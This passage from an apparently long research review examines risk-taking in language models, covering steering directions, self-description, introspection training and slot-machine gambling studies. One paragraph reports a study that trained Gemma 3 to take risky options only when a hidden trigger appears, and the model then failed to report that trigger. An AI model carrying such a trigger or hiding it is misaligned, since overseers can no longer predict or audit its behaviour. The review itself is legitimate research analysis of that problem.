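where x is the layer's input, a and b are lists of numbers that training adjusts, and c is a constant. Since a · x is a single number, the addition always points along b, and the input only determines how far it goes and whether it is positive or negative. Training a rank-1 addition therefore amounts to finding one direction and a rule for how strongly to apply it.

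Wang and colleagues used a larger LoRA adapter that could have pushed the model's states in many directions, but it learned to push them along almost the same line everywhere, even when the model read an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. When they converted the direction for safe choices into words, the top ten words included "cautious" and "lowering". They also trained a single direction on the choices without LoRA, and this changed the model's self-description about as well as LoRA did.

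They suggest that the original model already has a general representation of risk that it uses for many purposes. Pushing the model towards that representation easily produces risky choices and also changes how the model describes itself. Because the choices and the self-descriptions have a common cause, the model can describe its choices correctly without observing them.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same in instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the model that was cautious on DOSPERT but sometimes went bankrupt on the slot machine. A rank-1 addition to one layer was enough to make all its test answers match its training. The test questions included "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and a request to rate its risk attitude from 0 to 100.

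They also trained copies of a Qwen model on either risky choices or insecure computer code, to test whether the models had developed a general ability to describe themselves. The directions from the two kinds of training were nearly at right angles. Adding a direction from the code training produced answers that fitted the risk training only about 10% of the time. The link between choices and self-descriptions therefore seems specific to each topic.

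### Why training and steering may give different results

The training examples covered many kinds of situations, so a direction that worked in all of them had to be fairly general. Kocielnik and colleagues built their own-choice directions from one game at a time, and there is no reason to expect a direction that represents good odds on a card board to change a personality score. The fine-tuned models also chose between described options, while the card and balloon tasks required a number. A choice labelled "risky" in ordinary language may be closer to a self-description than a count of cards is.

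Kocielnik and colleagues accept that training may strengthen a link that is weak in the original model. A researcher could test this in gambling by fine-tuning Gemma on risky choices and then having it play the slot machine. If both its bets and its self-rating rose, the training would have linked stated preferences to enacted ones. If only the self-rating rose, the training would have linked one kind of stated preference to another, which is all the self-description experiments have shown so far.

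A habit that depends on the situation may be harder for a model to describe. Wang and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 to choose the risky option only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and the safe option otherwise. It learned this almost perfectly but was poor at reporting that it had a trigger. Betley and colleagues had more success with their models. Loss chasing is a similar habit, triggered by a loss. A model could pick it up in training and still describe itself as generally cautious.

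### Can models learn to report how they decide?

Researchers can also train the reports directly. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of invented characters. Each character gave a random weight to every attribute of the options, and the training examples showed only the resulting choices. The researchers then asked the models for the weights in a separate context. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that the answers correlated with the weights behind the models' choices at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with about zero for models without the training.

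Further training on accurate reports raised these correlations to about 0.75 for new kinds of decision. It also helped with preferences the researchers had not trained into the models. For characters the models had never seen, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini. The models were choosing between described options with no balance at stake, but similar training might improve a model's reports of how it sizes its bets.

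*Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that the training may have stored facts about the characters' preferences alongside the preferences themselves. The model would then report its preferences by recalling those facts, without access to the process that produces its choices. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses a similar design and separately measures how well the model's reports match its actual choices, whether or not those choices match what the training was meant to instil. A recalled fact could score well on this measure and would be good enough for forecasting bets, but it could become wrong if later training changed the model's choices but not the stored fact.

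## Are models imitating gamblers, following the prompt or showing a preference?

A model that bets more after a loss may be imitating how people gamble in its training text, doing what it takes the prompt to ask for, or acting on a preference of its own. A preference here means a stable disposition to accept some risks and avoid others, and it does not require feelings. Lee and colleagues likewise use "addiction-like" to describe a pattern of behaviour, not craving.

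| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Human-like mistakes, mostly when the prompt resembles a familiar story, such as a night at a casino | Mistakes that people don't make, or equally frequent mistakes in unfamiliar settings |
| Prompt-following | Risk-taking that changes with the instruction, in the direction it asks for | The same bets under opposite instructions |
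| Preference | The same attitude to risk across wordings, tasks and sessions | An attitude that reverses when only the wording changes |

More than one explanation can be true, because imitation concerns where a behaviour comes from and preference concerns how stable it is. A habit that a model learned from stories about gamblers would also be a preference if it appeared in every task.

### Showing a model another player's game

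Lee and colleagues tested for imitation by adding a worked example to the slot-machine prompt. The example player bet cautiously in one version and raised the stakes in the other. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played 100 games per example under fixed betting and 100 per example under variable betting with a maximum stake of $70. This gave six comparisons between the two examples.

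The escalating example clearly raised the bankruptcy rate in only one of the six models, Gemini, which went bankrupt in 21% of variable-betting games after the cautious example and 52% after the escalating one. The corresponding rates were 4% and 8% for GPT-4o mini and 0% and 2% for GPT-4.1 mini, differences that chance could explain. Llama 3.1 8B, which Lee and colleagues tested separately, went bankrupt in about 82% of variable-betting games after either example.

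Lee and colleagues infer from this that imitation explains little of the gap in bankruptcy between fixed and variable betting. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that one example in the prompt rarely changes how these models bet. A model unaffected by that example could still be reproducing what it learned from the many stories and articles about gambling in its training data. Llama's 82% after both examples is what one would expect from a learned pattern too strong for one example to change.

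These models may also be unable to pick up an attitude to risk from examples at all. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, put up to 40 sample choices between gambles into the prompt, all following one utility function, and asked models to choose in the same way. More samples did not bring the models' choices closer to that function. One of the models was the version of Llama that played the slot machine. If 40 examples and a request to follow them have no effect, the failure of one example game is only weak evidence about imitation in general.

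Both example games also overstate the balance after a win by one stake. A model that took the payout from the example would think a win earns $3 of profit per dollar staked instead of $2. At a 30% chance of winning, each dollar staked would then gain 20 cents on average, so betting would be sensible. The error is larger in the escalating game, where the winning stake is $40 instead of $20, so it may account for part of Gemini's response.

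### What the slot-machine prompt changes

Instructions had a much larger effect than examples. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues added a statement that the game has a negative expected value and that stopping at once maximises expected value. Under variable betting, this lowered the bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 15% to zero for Gemma 2 9B, and from 82% to 47% for Llama. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this experiment, with or without the statement. Across all five models, the average gap between variable and fixed betting shrank from 22 percentage points to 8.

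This fits prompt-following, but it also fits a model that wants to keep its money and has not realised that the game is unfavourable. The statement gives both the fact and the conclusion. Giving only the odds helped less. Lee and colleagues built their main prompts from up to five optional additions, one of which states the win rate and another the payout. Among prompts with the same number of additions, those that included both had bankruptcy rates about 5 to 8 percentage points lower than the rest. Most of the models therefore seem either not to draw the conclusion from the odds or not to act on it until the prompt states it.

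Llama's remaining 47% is hard to explain under either account. A model that followed the statement would have stopped, and so would one that understood the statement and wanted to keep its money.

The models' risk-taking also changed too much with the combined additions to the prompt to reflect a stable attitude to risk. Across four models under variable betting, the bankruptcy rate rose from 11.5% with no additions to 59% with all five. In a comparison with equal maximum stakes, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini never went bankrupt under the plain prompt. With all five additions and a $70 limit, they went bankrupt in 40% and 56% of variable-betting games, respectively.

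None of the five prompt additions includes a request for large bets, though. One is a statement that a hidden pattern may exist, another is an instruction to maximise reward, and a third is an instruction for the model to set its own target. In the investment game, the target instruction raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, while the reward instruction made no difference. The models were told to base their decisions on the target, but in 25% to 37% of games they raised a target they had explicitly stated, so they were not simply following the instruction.

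The additions may therefore work as cues rather than instructions. Casinos, targets and hidden patterns are familiar from stories in which the gambler usually keeps playing. If models respond to these cues, following the prompt and imitating people are parts of the same process. Lee and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a longer prompt gives a model more material for justifying a risk.

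### Do more advanced models answer more like people?

If models imitate people, better models might imitate them more closely. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, looked for this trend in 12 models released between 2022 and 2024. The models came from four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama), each represented by a large recent model, a smaller recent one and an older one. Each model answered each of 16 questions from the psychology literature about 100 times. Six questions ask for stated preferences, mostly about risk, and ten concern beliefs, such as whether a coin is "due" to land on heads.

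One preference question comes from Kahneman and Tversky. In the first part, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 more or nothing. In the second, it has received $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Counting the initial money, both parts offer $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first part and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in every run, while Llama 3 70B always took the certain option.

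Bini and colleagues classed each answer as rational, human-like (the usual human mistake) or other. They then compared the large recent models with the older and smaller ones, allowing for differences between families:

| Comparison | Type of question | Change in rational answers (percentage points) | Change in human-like answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent rather than older | Preferences | −23 | +27 |
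| Recent rather than older | Beliefs | +41 | −33 |
| Large rather than small | Preferences | −33 | +22 (not significant) |
| Large rather than small | Beliefs | +24 | −16 |

More advanced models gave more human-like answers about preferences and more accurate ones about beliefs. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six preference questions, compared with one for the older Claude 2. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, compared with two for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

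Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power help models find the right answers to factual questions. Their comparison can't test this because all 12 models had some training on human feedback.

Memorised textbook answers could explain both trends. The textbook answer to a question about beliefs is usually the correct one, while the textbook answer to the $1,000 question is what most people choose. A larger model that has memorised more of these answers would therefore be more accurate on belief questions and more human-like on the $1,000 question. The $1,000 question is easy to recognise because it uses Kahneman and Tversky's original amounts.

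New material would be a better test. Bini and colleagues used some when they showed models price charts for 1,000 stocks and asked how much to invest. People invest more when the eye-catching parts of a chart show good returns. Bini and colleagues report that, on most measures, larger models' investments depended more on the returns in those parts than smaller models' did. But the smaller models' response was generally negative, and adding the published coefficients gives a response for the larger models that is close to zero or negative in five of six cases. Only Claude 3 Opus clearly responded as people do, and only on one of the two measures.

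The models also did not copy every human mistake. One question tests whether respondents give small probabilities too much weight, as prospect theory predicts people will. None of the four large recent models ever gave the human answer to it. If these models imitate gamblers, they do not reproduce all of prospect theory.

Bini and colleagues also define "rational" narrowly. In the $1,000 question, it means taking the certain amount both times. An agent with a taste for risk could also maximise expected utility by gambling both times, but they class that pattern as "other". A fall in rational answers could therefore partly reflect more risk-seeking rather than more mistakes.

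### When a warning makes the mistake more common

Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the models' mistakes. When they added a sentence asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility, the share of rational answers to the preference questions rose by about 4 percentage points. Asking it to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by about the same amount. Both changes were in the direction of the instruction, but they were small.

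On three questions about prospect theory, Bini and colleagues used a prompt that told models to act as rational investors. They then added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the models to avoid the mistakes described in the summary. With this addition, the share of rational answers fell by 29 percentage points and the share of human-like answers rose by 20.

Prompt-following cannot easily explain a change in the opposite direction to the instruction, but imitation can explain it if the description of how people choose affected the models more than the request not to choose that way. Bini and colleagues suspect information overload instead. Testing the models with an equally long summary on an unrelated subject would help to distinguish imitation from overload. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), whose title suggests imitation, uses a related design in which models read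 an abstract about loss aversion, or no text, before accepting or rejecting a series of lotteries.

### What later training adds

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then use instruction tuning to teach it to answer requests. If attitudes to risk come mainly from imitating human text, base models should already have them. Wang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of two small models, along with two models trained for mathematics or reasoning. They tested the models with the Grable–Lytton scale of risk tolerance and then with a large set of randomly generated gambles.

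| Model | Score, neutral prompt | Score, bold prompt | Score, cautious prompt | Choices predicted by the best utility function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 74% |
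| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 60% |

With a neutral prompt, all six models fell into the questionnaire's "average" category. Instruction tuning made the scores respond much more to the prompt. Llama's scores under the bold and cautious prompts differed by 10 points before tuning and 27 after. This is direct evidence that models follow the prompt when answering questionnaires, and it shows that developers train them to do so.

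The last column of the table shows how well a fitted utility function predicted choices that Wang and colleagues had not used to fit it. Instruction-tuned models were easier to predict, so the training that made them better at following instructions also seems to have made their choices more consistent. That is evidence for a preference of some kind, though not necessarily for caution, since many of the best-fitting functions were not concave. Predictability alone is weak evidence of a preference, however. If a model picks the riskier gamble 94% of the time, always guessing "riskier" will predict its choices with 94% accuracy.

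Wang and colleagues conclude that models trained further with human feedback fit utility functions less well. Their evidence comes from the mathematics and reasoning models, which differ from the others in more ways than human feedback. The low figure for the DeepSeek model also contrasts with the very consistent choices of the larger reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested. Wang and colleagues note that reasoning models sometimes failed to reach a final answer, which may have made their choices look more erratic.

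Further training on choices could give models a specific attitude to risk. Wang and colleagues generated choices from a target utility function, then used direct preference optimisation to train the models to prefer those choices to the alternatives. The trained models made the intended choice in 85% to 98% of new pairs. One target was strongly risk-seeking (γ = −5), so an agent with this function would value a 50% chance of $100 at about $89.

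The effect also spread beyond the training format. The models still mostly made the intended choice when given four gambles. On DOSPERT, the risk-seeking version gave the boldest answers about finance and rated risky activities as less dangerous, but its answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life changed much less. Training can therefore give a model something like a preference about money that holds across several kinds of question. These are all stated preferences, and Wang and colleagues did not test the trained models in a game with a running balance.

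Other work also points to a large role for pretraining, the first stage of training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compared the effects of the base model, the instruction data and random variation in training on 32 cognitive biases, and concluded that the biases originate in pretraining and that finetuning modifies them. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) asked base and instruction-tuned models how much they would pay to play several versions of a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected value. When models answered directly with no sampling randomness, instruction tuning left the bid unchanged in 86 of 140 comparisons, lowered it in 32 and raised it in 22. A model that bids low, as people do, may not have reached its bid by the same reasoning.

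### The case for and against a preference

One argument that models have preferences is that they behave differently under identical instructions. The six models in the slot-machine study received the same 32 prompts, yet under variable betting Gemma went bankrupt in 5% of games and Llama in 72%, so something in the models must account for the difference. Five of six models also kept the same order of boldness across flying a drone, assessing patients and investing. Sun and colleagues suggest that such attitudes arise from training on human decisions and feedback.

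In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) studied preferences more broadly, using 20 models that had to carry out the tasks they chose. They found stable preferences, including an aversion to tedious work. The preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models, and the training objectives did not explain many of them. The choices were between tasks, not gambles, but the study answers the objection that a model's choices are always just words.

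Defenders of the view that models show a preference can add that people's choices also depend on wording. Participants in Heimer and colleagues' experiments reversed their pattern of stopping when the question changed, and few would conclude that they had no preferences. Defenders can also argue that a taste learned from other people is still one's own.

Critics can reply that the models may differ for reasons other than their attitudes to risk. Llama may go bankrupt more often because it calculates badly, responds more strongly to casino language, or is less likely to end a game it has begun. The sixth model in Sun and colleagues' study moved from most cautious to boldest when the task changed. The two GPT models never went bankrupt under the original prompt, but did so in about half of games after a few sentences were added. Heimer and colleagues' participants did not go from almost no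 risk to frequent ruin when the question was reworded.

The steering experiments also support the critics, since no single direction inside the models controlled both questionnaire answers and card choices. But a preference could be confined to one kind of task. The direction that raised Gemma's slot-machine bets often had the same effect in other gambling games, which would be consistent with a disposition to bet that is limited to gambling.

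### Observations that fit more than one explanation

Loss chasing is weaker evidence of imitation than it seems. In Lee and colleagues' slot-machine games with variable betting, the models' bet-to-balance ratio rose by an average of 58% after a loss and 28% after a win. Human gamblers also have reasons to bet more in both cases, since they try to win back losses and gamble freely with winnings they regard as the casino's money. Some human motive can explain almost any change in the stake, so finding one that fits does little to show that the models are copying people.

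Chance can also produce such figures, because Lee and colleagues count every fall in the ratio as zero before averaging. If a model ignored its results and staked either 10% or 20% of its balance at random, the ratio would double a quarter of the time and count as no rise otherwise, so the average "increase" would be 25% after both wins and losses. The difference between 58% and 28% is therefore better evidence of a reaction to losing than the 58% alone. Part of that difference is still mechanical, since a loss shrinks the balance and so raises the ratio even when the dollar stake stays the same.

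The models' written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. In all six models, words such as "recover" and "win back" appeared more often when the prompt asked for a target. The models could be imitating how gamblers talk, responding to the prompt, or expressing a real aim. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a slot-machine study of GPT-4.1, cites work by Turpin and colleagues which argues that a model may confidently explain its output without describing how it produced it.

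| Observation | Imitation | Prompt-following | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions to the prompt greatly raise bankruptcy | Fits, if they act as story cues | Fits only loosely, as none asks for large bets | Does not fit |
| Stating that stopping is best nearly ends bankruptcy for Gemini and Gemma | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits, if the models want money and had misjudged the game |
| Llama still goes bankrupt in 47% of games after that statement | Fits, as a strong habit | Does not fit | Fits only if Llama likes to gamble at a loss |
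| A warning about human mistakes makes them more common | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Models differ widely under the same prompts | Fits, if some imitate more | Fits, if some obey more | Fits |

The evidence best supports prompt-following as the explanation for how much risk a given model takes, if prompt-following includes responding to cues as well as obeying instructions. Imitation of gamblers is a plausible source of those responses, but the example-game experiment neither confirms it nor rules it out. The evidence for a general risk preference is weaker and comes mostly from stable differences between models and from described gambles. A mixture of these explanations fits Llama best, since it has a strong tendency to keep betting whenever it can choose the stake, and an explicit statement about expected value weakens that tendency but does not remove it. Gemini's betting depends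 far more than Llama's on what it has just read.
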